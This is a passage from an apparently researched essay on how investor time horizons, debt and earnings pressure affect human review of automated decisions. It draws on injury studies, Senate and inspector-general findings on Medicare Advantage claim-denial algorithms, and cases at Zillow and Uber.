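| Pay of the chief executive and finance chief | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that either leaves within a year | 2.8 points lower, from an average of 12.3% |
| Share return around the announcement | 4.4 points higher |

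Accounting rules explain why companies don't cut spending on buildings and equipment to meet forecasts. Companies subtract research and administrative wages from profit at once but spread the cost of a building over many years, so cancelling the building barely raises this year's profit. Reviewers' wages usually reduce profit at once too. Terry stresses that meeting a forecast does not cause these differences in spending. They appear in the comparison because companies that cut spending to reach the forecast end up in the group that just met it.

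Suppose an insurer with 100 million shares is heading for a quarterly profit of 49 cents a share when analysts expect 50. Ignoring tax, it needs another $1 million. If it spends $12 million a year on human review, that is one month's spending. Dismissing reviewers might not save the money in time, since the company may owe them severance pay. It could save money sooner by cutting overtime and contractors and raising the remaining reviewers' quotas. Earnings pressure may therefore reduce review to a formality before it leads to job cuts.

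### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Workplace safety is the nearest thing to human review that researchers have measured. Companies pay now for training, supervision and maintenance to prevent accidents that are rare and may be years away. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, write that companies do not generally track what they spend on safety, and that managers struggle to justify the spending to investors because serious accidents are infrequent. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. The federal Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the explosion on a decision not to replace a worn valve, and linked that decision to pressure to cut costs.

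Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at American companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with injuries at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The study used 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies (MEC&F Expert Engineers, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, 2017). About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second (OHS Insider, *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*). After allowing for other differences between companies, the injury rate was 5–15% higher in the first group.

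Companies that just met their forecasts had more injuries than those that missed them, so poor business alone is unlikely to explain the result. Caskey and Ozel link the extra injuries to unusual cuts in discretionary spending and to heavier workloads. For reviewers of AI, the equivalent of a heavier workload is a higher quota.

The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. This agrees with Shavell's theory that companies take more care when they pay for the harm.

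*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where unions or internal controls are weak. Managers at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. These findings are compatible with evidence that analysts' attention can make work more dangerous, because an analyst can both set a profit forecast that managers strain to meet and ask questions that make them careful. Analysts could have a similar effect on human review if they asked how many AI decisions a company's reviewers check and how many they overturn.

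### Debt and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw studied 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009, using 43,721 yearly injury records from individual workplaces. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical amount of variation in the sample, injuries were 5.6% higher the following year. At the average workplace, that would mean about 44 injuries per 1,000 employees instead of 41. Injuries rose after debt increased but did not predict later increases in debt, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the borrowing.

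Companies with more debt may differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies with large loans about to fall due had to find cash.
- Rising oil prices gave oil producers more money to spend at their other businesses.

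Injuries broadly fell where companies gained cash and rose where they lost it, particularly at companies with more debt. The estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4–11.9%. The oil test covers only 19 affected companies, and none of the three tests is a true experiment, but a single alternative explanation would have to fit all three. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) adds that safety worsens when lenders intervene after a company breaks the terms of a loan.

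None of this depends on the owner's horizon. A family that meant to keep its company forever would have needed the same cash in 2008 if its loan fell due. These findings also do not fit Jensen's view that debt mainly removes waste. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more injuries were worth less, which suggests that some had cut safety spending that would have paid for itself.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company short of money can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule. Similarly, human review of deployed AI can comply with the rules even when it is only nominal.

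Buyouts usually add debt, so injuries at listed companies may have fallen after buyouts because relief from quarterly forecasts, or better management, outweighed the effect of the added debt. If so, a buyout could improve human review at a company that had been struggling to meet forecasts and weaken it at one that takes on more debt than it can comfortably repay.

### How human review differs from workplace safety

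People affected by AI decisions often lack the protections that weakened the effect of earnings pressure on injuries in Caskey and Ozel's study. Injured workers usually know they are hurt, their employer has to log the injury, and they may belong to a union that bargains over safety. A tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program may never learn why, and no official count includes the mistake. Pressure that raises injuries by about 12% could therefore do more damage to human review, although nobody can convert the injury figure into an estimate of that damage.

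Some of the research Cohn and Wardlaw cite is about customers rather than employees, which makes it closer to most uses of AI. Airlines in financial distress lost more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, and companies with more debt were more likely to recall products. But passengers quickly notice a lost suitcase and can choose another airline next time.

The comparison can also exaggerate the danger. Unlike an injury, a fall in the hours people spend on review may not be a harm, as the Swedish breast screening trial showed.

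### Fast-trading shareholders

Pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions own much of the stock market. Bushee (1998), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, studied companies that could reverse a fall in earnings by cutting R&D. Managers were less likely to make the cut when institutions owned more of the company. But they were more likely to do so when institutions that trade rapidly and follow price trends held an extremely large share.

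Short-term investors may prefer companies that would have cut research anyway. *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* tries to address this by following companies that joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, since joining an index changes who owns the shares. Companies with the largest increases in short-term ownership cut long-term investment and reported higher profits. Their share prices rose and later fell back, which would happen if buyers failed to notice the cuts at first.

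*Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, however, found that fast-trading institutions had as positive an effect on innovation as committed ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?* (2023) reports the usual negative link between fast traders and patents, but warns that unobserved features of a company could explain both the presence of fast traders and the lower number of patents. The evidence on short-term shareholders is therefore weaker than the evidence on debt, and it concerns innovation rather than safety.

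*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compares listed companies with unlisted ones of similar size in the same industry, using more than 400,000 yearly records from 2001 to 2011. Unlisted companies invested more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in opportunities. In an earlier version of the research, unlisted companies invested nearly 10% of their assets a year and listed ones 4%, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*. The difference in responsiveness disappeared where share prices did not react to earnings news, which is good evidence that stock market pressure contributes to it.

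The owners of these unlisted companies often managed them too, so the companies are a poor guide to those that a PE fund controls. Owners who respond quickly to opportunities may also stop spending quickly when it is no longer profitable, so they might dismiss unnecessary reviewers sooner than a listed company would.

### Managers may be less patient than shareholders

In the survey by Graham and colleagues, more than three-quarters of executives agreed that managers want to meet earnings targets partly out of concern for their reputations. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." This suggests that a long-term owner could still have managers who focus on the short term if it judges them by yearly results.

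Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, tested what happens when executives' pay depends more on long-term results, for example through shares they cannot sell for some years. They collected 808 shareholder proposals for such pay from 1997 to 2012, of which 65 came within five percentage points of the threshold for passing. A company where 50.1% of votes favoured a proposal should closely resemble one where 49.9% did, so a later difference between them probably comes from the vote.

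Share prices rose by 1.14% more on the day of the meeting if a proposal narrowly passed than if it narrowly failed. After a proposal passed, profits dipped slightly in the following year and then improved. The companies also spent more on R&D, and outside raters gave them better scores for how they treated employees and the environment. Boards did not have to follow the votes, but long-term pay rose after proposals passed.

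Longer pay horizons might therefore also protect human review, though the effect on customers is doubtful. Before running their tests, Flammer and Bansal argued that a longer horizon was unlikely to change how much attention managers give paying customers, because managers attend to them anyway. But reviewers often protect customers who cannot tell how much checking they get, or people who are not customers, such as job applicants. Flammer and Bansal's results come from companies that activist shareholders had targeted, and may not hold at smaller companies that attract no activists.

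### The case that short-termism does little damage

Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, argues in the book *Missing the Target* (2022) that stock-market short-termism has had little effect on the American economy as a whole. If it were severe, corporate R&D should have shrunk, but it has grown. Investment in buildings and equipment has also weakened in countries where stock markets have less influence. Investors have paid very high prices for technology companies whose profits lay far in the future. If a listed company passes up a good project because of quarterly pressure, an unlisted company or a start-up can take it on, so the economy loses less than the company does.

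Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang studied activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company and press its managers for changes. They followed about 2,000 campaigns that began between 1994 and 2007 for five years each, and found no later decline in operating performance and no reversal of the initial rise in share prices. These results do not support critics' claim that the funds raise the share price by cutting investment and leave before the damage appears. The results also held for the campaigns that critics fear most, which pushed companies to borrow more, invest less or pay more to shareholders.

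Terry agrees that owners can gain from short-term pressure. In Terry's model, managers enjoy running large research programmes and spend too much on them, so boards use earnings targets to limit the spending. Terry estimates the gain at about 1% of a company's value. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Flammer and Bansal's finding that share prices rise when managers get longer-term incentives, though shareholders in the companies they studied may already have thought the pressure excessive.

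But companies also learn from each other's research, and society loses that benefit when a company cuts its research. Terry estimates that earnings pressure slows American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 0.25% of output over five years. This is small enough to be consistent with Roe's argument about the whole economy, but Terry considers it a meaningful cost.

Roe's argument applies poorly to human review. Rivals can take up a research project that a company abandons, but they won't check an insurer's denials when the insurer stops doing so. Large harm to a few thousand patients would also barely show up in national statistics. The evidence on activists has a similar gap, since it measures profits and share prices. If the harm from wrong denials falls on patients, an insurer could cut review and still perform well for shareholders for more than five years. These critics'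 work does make it less likely that investors routinely push companies into cuts that harm the companies themselves.

### Venture funds near their deadline

Venture funds allow a cleaner test of the owner's horizon because the time left before a fund must close varies while the type of owner stays the same, and because start-ups tend to have little debt. According to *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups*, funds typically last up to 12 years, and the companies they sell near the end of that period fetch lower prices.

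Yao and O'Neill (2022), in *Venture capital exit pressure and venture exit*, followed 219 venture-backed American makers of surgical devices. As a fund's deadline approached, companies were sold or closed sooner, but they did not go public sooner. Reaching important milestones did not protect them from a cheap sale or closure. Boards with more independent directors were slower to close a company and quicker to sell it at a high price.

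Innovation seems to benefit when investors have more time. In *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, Barrot (2014) found that funds with long horizons choose younger companies, whose patent holdings then grow more. In *The VC Fund Lifecycle Dynamics*, Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues (2023) found that investments made early in a fund's life are more likely to end in a successful sale or listing. They attribute this partly to longer support from the fund and partly to better founders choosing younger funds.

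These studies show that deadlines affect when investors sell, but they do not show that deadlines make products less safe. A hurried sale could even improve human review if the buyer were a large company with experienced reviewers. Researchers could test the effect of deadlines by comparing the numbers of reviewers and uncorrected errors at similar AI start-ups, some backed by a fund in its fourth year and others by one in its eleventh.

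### Investor horizons and AI

Research connecting investors' horizons with AI has only begun to appear. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied "AI washing" (exaggerating the use of AI) at Chinese listed companies from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured companies' claims using financial reports and investor presentations, and actual investment using patents, spending on AI assets and technical staff pay. Claims did not predict later investment. Share prices of companies with the most exaggerated claims rose for three to six months and then fell.

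Long-term investors such as social security funds reduced their holdings in companies whose claims about AI far exceeded their investment in it, and visits to the companies helped them spot the gap. A visit could also show an investor how many people review a system's output and how quickly they work. But these investors were looking for companies that spent too little on AI, rather than companies that did too little to check it. Pressure to prove that its AI is real could lead a company to automate faster.

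*Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (2026) notes that little research has tested whether investors prefer AI plans centred on people to plans for replacing them, but describes cases in which they seemed to. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, raises the concern that investors who use AI to analyse company news in real time could make boards more short-sighted.

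*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) compares replacing employees with AI to technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that need repair later. On this argument, a company that dismisses experienced claims staff saves money immediately but may later have nobody who can recognise the software's mistakes. Pak's project *Ownership, Corporate Ambidexterity, and AI Adoption* comes closest to the question of ownership. It compares companies owned by private equity and hedge funds with companies owned by long-term institutions, and examines whether short-term owners use AI mainly to monitor and optimise existing work while long-term owners use it to develop something new.

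## Documents and audits from health insurers that automate claim review

Health insurers have disclosed far more than most deployers about how they combine software with human reviewers. Much of the material concerns Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers cover more than half of Medicare's members. The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations read over 280,000 pages from the three largest of these insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS (which owns Aetna), for the report *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The pages include minutes of meetings at which managers approved software, and estimates of how much denials saved.

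*Largest MA Organizations Have Disproportionate Denial Rates for Some Post-Acute Care*, from the advocacy group Medicare Rights Center, points out that the government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they can profit when a member uses less care. Post-acute care, which patients need after leaving hospital, offers some of the largest savings. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. It paid $24,000 for a stay in an inpatient rehabilitation facility, which provides intensive therapy, for example after a stroke, and $43,000 for one in a long-term acute care hospital, which treats very ill patients for weeks. Thirty days of home visits cost about $1,900 in 2022.

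### naviHealth under four owners

naviHealth, a company in Tennessee, manages post-acute care for insurers. Its nH Predict algorithm estimates how much care a patient will need by looking at similar patients. In a case from June 2019, a naviHealth document projected that a patient would need 16.6 days in a skilled nursing facility. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied coverage on the 17th day.

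The company has had both private equity and stock-market owners:

| Main owner | Type | Period | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe | PE firm | Until 2015 | Early investor |
| Cardinal Health | Listed health care company | 2015–2018 | $290 million for 71% |
| Clayton, Dubilier & Rice (CD&R) | PE firm | 2018–2020 | About $650 million for 55% |
| Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group | Subsidiary of a listed company | Since 2020 | Deal valued naviHealth at $2.5 billion |

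Venture Nashville's *Early exit* credits Tom Scully, a Welsh Carson partner, with NaviHealth's original business plan. Welsh Carson kept a minority interest after the 2015 sale, McKnight's reported. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Clayton, Dubilier & Rice on Its Joint Investment* (2018) reports that Cardinal kept about 45% in 2018, with a right to buy the business back. Cardinal instead sold that stake to OptumHealth, a business within Optum, according to Jones Day's *Cardinal Health sold minority ownership in NaviHealth, Inc. to OptumHealth* (2020).

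CD&R owned its stake in naviHealth for only 21 months and reportedly received $1.1 billion for it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Optum scoops up post-acute care company NaviHealth*. The reported prices imply that naviHealth's total value roughly doubled, but the number of people whose care it managed also rose, from 2.5 million to 4.5 million. New customers could explain most of the increase, so the profit is not evidence that CD&R cut human review. Healthcare Dive reported in 2018 that naviHealth was already advertising a reduction of more than 15% in post-acute spending when CD&R arrived. It was therefore selling lower spending before either CD&R or Optum owned it.

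### Faster reviews and more denials at UnitedHealthcare

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Based on the number of requests, that is about 26,000 denials in 2020 and 75,000 in 2022. The company's denial rate for all types of care hardly changed, at 7.3% in 2019 and 7.6% in 2022, so the overall rate did not show the increase.

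In early 2021 an internal committee considered two new tools. The first, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed nurses and doctors to important evidence in a patient's file. In tests it shortened each review by six to ten minutes. The committee heard that the clinician still had to verify the evidence.

The second tool approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. In tests, this model led to faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The minutes attribute the increase to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model in May 2021.

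UnitedHealthcare's explanation may be correct, since software that finds an overlooked test result can improve a review. But a good tool should also find overlooked evidence in the patient's favour, and the subcommittee quotes no figures on how often this one did. If it mostly found reasons to refuse, automation bias could lead reviewers to refuse too often.

In 2021 UnitedHealthcare also began moving management of its members' post-acute care to naviHealth. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year of the new arrangement. A January 2022 presentation described a naviHealth employee completing nH Predict, an algorithm, while the patient was still in hospital, to determine the best placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions.

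All three insurers say that their software can only approve requests and that people make every final denial. The subcommittee accepts that this may be technically true, but suspects that some insurers pressed reviewers to follow the software. Its most specific evidence comes from journalists. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT in 2023 that UnitedHealth had told naviHealth employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length that the algorithm projected. Employees with such a target can disagree with the algorithm occasionally, but they will miss the target if they do so often. A person would still make each decision, but the review would be largely nominal.

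Families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool to override doctors and that 90% of the resulting denials were wrong. The 90% refers only to denials that patients appealed, which were probably less justified than the rest. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, but the judge did not rule on whether they had. Patients have also sued Humana over its use of algorithms, according to Healthcare Dive.

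### Why CVS kept reviewing requests it might deny

The CVS documents show much smaller estimated savings from approving admissions without human review than from denying them. In an October 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It also estimated that 225,000 denials of such requests had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each, roughly 145 times the saving from an automated approval.

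CVS had tested this trade-off in 2019 with a model that predicted which requests its staff would approve. When set to maximise savings, the model approved 1.5% of requests that CVS thought it should have denied. When set to maximise automatic approvals, it approved 2.1%. That difference turned a net saving of $3.6 million into a loss of more than $400,000. The error rate was 5.2% for post-acute requests and 0.5% for acute hospital care. A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall. CVS told the subcommittee that it did not use these models to decide on admissions during the years of the inquiry.

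By late 2022, CVS was automatically approving 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures but only 11% of requests about admission to a facility or the length of a stay. Earlier that year, managers had set aside a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

CVS thus had a reason to keep human review where it prevented expensive approvals. An insurer saves money when a reviewer stops a wrongful approval and loses money when a reviewer stops a wrongful denial, so the number of reviewers is a poor measure of how well the insurer protects patients. Researchers would also need to know which errors the reviewers look for and what happens when they find one.

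The company did plan to give its reviewers more work. In January 2019 it expected 16% more requests for surgery and other procedures in the division that covered Medicare Advantage, but 9% fewer clinical staff to review them (220 instead of 242). That meant 28% more requests per person. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations attributes the plan to automation projects, but the main one it names did not start until August 2020. Unless other software took up the difference, reviewers in 2019 would have had less time for each request. CVS was a listed company that had just completed its $69 billion purchase of Aetna, partly with borrowed money, so pressure from shareholders or lenders may have contributed, although the documents do not establish either.

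A yearly deadline also put pressure on CVS to find savings. In April 2021 a CVS vice president had about a week to identify $19.5 million in Medicare savings for 2022, apparently because the company was preparing its bid to offer plans that year. The largest proposed saving came from Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities and reduce spending there. CVS first expected it to save $10–15 million over three years, and by November it expected $77.3 million. CVS ended the programme in 2023. Every Medicare Advantage insurer has to submit such bids, so even one with patient owners faces this deadline.

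### Training at Humana and batch denials at Cigna

Insurers can also increase denials by training the people who review requests. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospital requests rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. In November and December 2021, it held two training sessions on these hospitals, each with more than 120 reviewers. The correct answer in both sample cases was to deny the request, and the December presentation stressed that the hospitals were expensive.

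The subcommittee suggests that this emphasis on cost increased denials. It had no documents showing that predictive software was responsible. But Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic, so 2020 is a misleading starting point. Its denial rate was already 57.3% in 2019, so it rose only about four percentage points over three years.

Under Humana's policy, clinicians using its AI tools were to keep the authority to decide. The subcommittee thinks naviHealth and other contractors may have had more freedom, because Humana used the term "augmented intelligence" for its own work and "artificial intelligence" for theirs. The difference in wording is weak evidence about what the contractors did.

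Cigna offers a clearer example of nominal review. Its PxDx system compares the code for a test or procedure with the codes for the patient's diagnosis, and flags claims that do not match its list. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors then signed denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

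Cigna responded that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. The company also said that PxDx does not block care because patients have already had the treatment. They may still get the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to continue. Cigna is a listed company, so reviews lasting seconds can happen without private equity ownership.

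### What happened when patients appealed

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two studies of 19 insurers that together covered 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, or about 17% of all denials. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the denials its members appealed.

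naviHealth processed half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers' own staff denied 11% and other contractors 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%. In *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, HHS OIG found lower reversal rates for the more expensive facilities: 36% for long-term hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

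Some patients almost certainly should have received approval the first time. But the reversal rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Healthcare Dive reports that the inspector general's data could not show whether particular denials were inappropriate. AHIP, an association of insurers, argues that many denials result from missing or incorrect paperwork. KFF suggests that star ratings may also explain some reversals. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public star rating. Insurers may therefore reverse even reasonable denials rather than defend them.

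None of these explanations makes a clinician's signature on the first denial very reassuring. If clinicians made all the decisions, as UnitedHealthcare says, they made many mistakes, ruled on incomplete files or reached conclusions that the company did not think worth defending. The inspector general did not study AI's role. A better test of that role would compare how often denials were reversed when reviewers had seen a prediction and when they had not.

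Appeals also take time. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports an average of six days between the original request and the decision on appeal. Patients often spend these days in the hospital.

### Did naviHealth's owners make the difference?

naviHealth had left private equity ownership before most of the documented rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials. The table compares UnitedHealthcare with Humana, which had been a naviHealth client since August 2017.

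| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare: skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare: inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 66% |
| UnitedHealthcare: long-term hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana: skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| Humana: inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% | 54% |
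| Humana: long-term hospitals | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% | 72% |

Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing requests rose by 11.2 percentage points, while Humana's fell by 0.8. Humana kept the same contract with naviHealth throughout, which suggests that naviHealth's sale to Optum was not enough on its own to raise denials. UnitedHealthcare, unlike Humana, gave naviHealth a new role in 2021 while also testing its own software.

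This comparison has weaknesses. Humana suspended prior authorization in some places during the pandemic, and naviHealth managed only part of Humana's post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had nearly tripled by 2020, before it moved this work to naviHealth. Humana's rate more than doubled between 2022 and June 2024. That makes its low rate in 2022 less reassuring, but a rise so long after the sale is hard to attribute to the new owner.

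The figures also cannot show whether naviHealth's reviews changed under CD&R, because they begin in 2019, after CD&R had bought its stake. naviHealth might have made its reviews stricter under CD&R and kept them that way under Optum. The case from June 2019 shows that naviHealth was already using nH Predict while CD&R owned it. The same chief executive, Clay Richards, ran the company before and after the sale to Optum, so the sale did not necessarily change its methods.

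An insurer can deny many requests without giving them to naviHealth. CVS handled its post-acute requests internally and denied 18.8% of those for skilled nursing in 2019, a higher rate than UnitedHealthcare's in any year in the table. CVS's rate was 19.7% in 2022.

In July 2026 two members of the subcommittee, a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the insurers that the disparities had persisted or grown. For UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cites the small rise in skilled nursing denials after 2022, but the company's denial rates for the other two types of facility fell. The comparison is also rough because it sets a single month against a full year. The letters to Humana and CVS mistakenly give the insurers' denial rates for long-term hospitals as their rates for inpatient rehabilitation.

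The letters do ask for information that could test the effect of ownership more directly, including how many employees, contractors and doctors each insurer has used to review post-acute requests each year since 2023. Together with the number of requests, these figures would show whether reviewers' workloads had increased. To learn how private equity ownership affected workloads, researchers would need the same figures from naviHealth from before 2018 onward.

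### Ownership and the payment rule

Every Medicare Advantage insurer has a financial reason to deny expensive care, whoever owns it. At traditional Medicare's 2022 rates, sending a patient home with visiting nurses instead of to a skilled nursing facility saved about $12,700. If patients appeal 18% of denials and win 95% of those appeals, the insurer keeps the saving in 83% of cases, for an average of about $10,600 per denial. This amount would be smaller if the insurer had negotiated lower prices, or if patients returned to hospital because they went home too soon.

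Most of these gains and costs arrive within weeks, so a short horizon is not needed to explain the denials. An owner who plans to sell next year has much the same incentive as one who plans to stay for decades, unless the long-term owner worries more about the company's reputation or future lawsuits.

But the payment rule cannot explain why insurers subject to it behave so differently. For-profit plans denied 13% of skilled nursing requests and nonprofit plans 8%, according to LeadingAge. The inspector general wrote that such differences suggest financial incentives may be part of the reason. However, *95% of SNF Denials of Care by MA Plans Overturned, Says OIG* (Connole, 2026) quotes the same study's finding that the three largest insurers, and Molina, which had the highest denial rate for skilled nursing, held only for-profit contracts. The gap could therefore partly reflect insurers' size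 or the policies of a few companies.

Smaller insurers tended to deny a smaller share of requests. The 16 outside the top three denied 42% of requests for long-term hospitals, while each of the top three denied more than 70%. But of two nonprofit organisations based in Pittsburgh that also run hospitals, UPMC denied 8% of these requests and Highmark Health more than 70%, so management, contractors and the mix of patients must matter too. Comparing for-profit and nonprofit plans also does not measure time horizons, because a for-profit insurer's shareholders may be patient or impatient.

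Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization, but in January 2026 it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six technology companies, each in a different state, use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for measures of quality. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, but that clinician works for the company, which earns more when spending falls.

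Some of the six companies, including Cohere Health and Innovaccer, have raised venture capital. Since all six work under the same payment formula, researchers could compare how often companies with different owners refuse requests, how long their clinicians spend on each refusal and how often providers later get those refusals reversed. But each state has only one company, so what looks like an effect of ownership could easily come from differences between the states.

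## Case records from housing, vehicles, social media and customer service

Few deployers outside health insurance have had to disclose how much human review they kept. The best records come from companies where something went wrong and a crash investigator, a regulator or shareholders then demanded information. These records can show how review weakened at one company, but not how often a type of owner causes failure. Suppose 1,000 companies with long-term owners and 100 with short-term owners remove review, and 2% of each group then have a disaster. The press would report 20 disasters in the first group and two in the second, although the risk was the same, and nobody would hear about the other 1,078 companies.

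A useful comparison covers companies with different owners and includes some where people were removed from the process and no harm followed. Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented example of removal without harm.

### Price add-ons at Zillow

Zillow, a listed American property website, began buying houses in 2018, when its growth had slowed and its share price was stagnant. Its new business, Zillow Offers, made instant cash offers based on an algorithm's valuation, renovated the houses and resold them. Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in 2019, aimed to buy 5,000 houses a month and reach $20 billion in revenue within five years. The whole company's revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion.

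The most detailed account of what happened next comes from investors who are suing the company. Their lead plaintiff, Jeremy Jaeger, alleges in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) that Zillow fell far behind its purchase targets in early 2021 because its algorithm underestimated how fast house prices were rising and its offers were too low. The executive in charge reportedly called the situation "code red".

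That spring, Zillow's managers started Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up with its rival Opendoor. According to press reports that Jaeger cites, Zillow built automatic add-ons into its pricing system, one of which could raise an offer by as much as 7%. The resulting offers were well above the market value that both the algorithm and Zillow's analysts had estimated. Zillow bought 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. Some employees complained that the company was paying too much, but managers largely ignored them or told them that the model was working as intended.

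According to Jaeger, managers at Zillow Offers overruled both the algorithm and the analysts. The analysts kept their jobs and still suggested prices, but the software then raised those prices automatically, so their review became largely a formality. This differs from the common description of Zillow Offers as a business that trusted its algorithm too much.

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business, wrote down the value of its houses by about $300 million and planned to lay off a quarter of its workforce. A judge certified a class action by investors in August 2024 and has scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. No court has yet decided whether the investors' allegations are true.

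The losses may have other explanations. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse's account of the case mentions allegations that house prices were hard to forecast, and that shortages of labour and supplies added to a backlog of houses. Jaeger also describes a backlog, but attributes it to Zillow cutting contractors' pay until they refused jobs. If prices had kept rising quickly, Zillow might have resold even houses it had overpaid for without a loss.

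Zillow's case partly fits Stein's theory that managers inflate the figures investors watch, with the number of houses bought, rather than profit, as the figure. But Zillow had to resell the houses within months, so its mistakes soon became visible. Its shareholders bore much of the loss, while people who sold houses to Zillow received more than the houses were worth. The shareholders therefore had strong reason to want a proper check on prices, but the company weakened that check.

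### The second operator in Uber's test cars

Uber was still private in 2017, when it reduced the number of people in its self-driving test cars. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought 15% of the company around that time. Uber was losing money and planned to go public in 2019.

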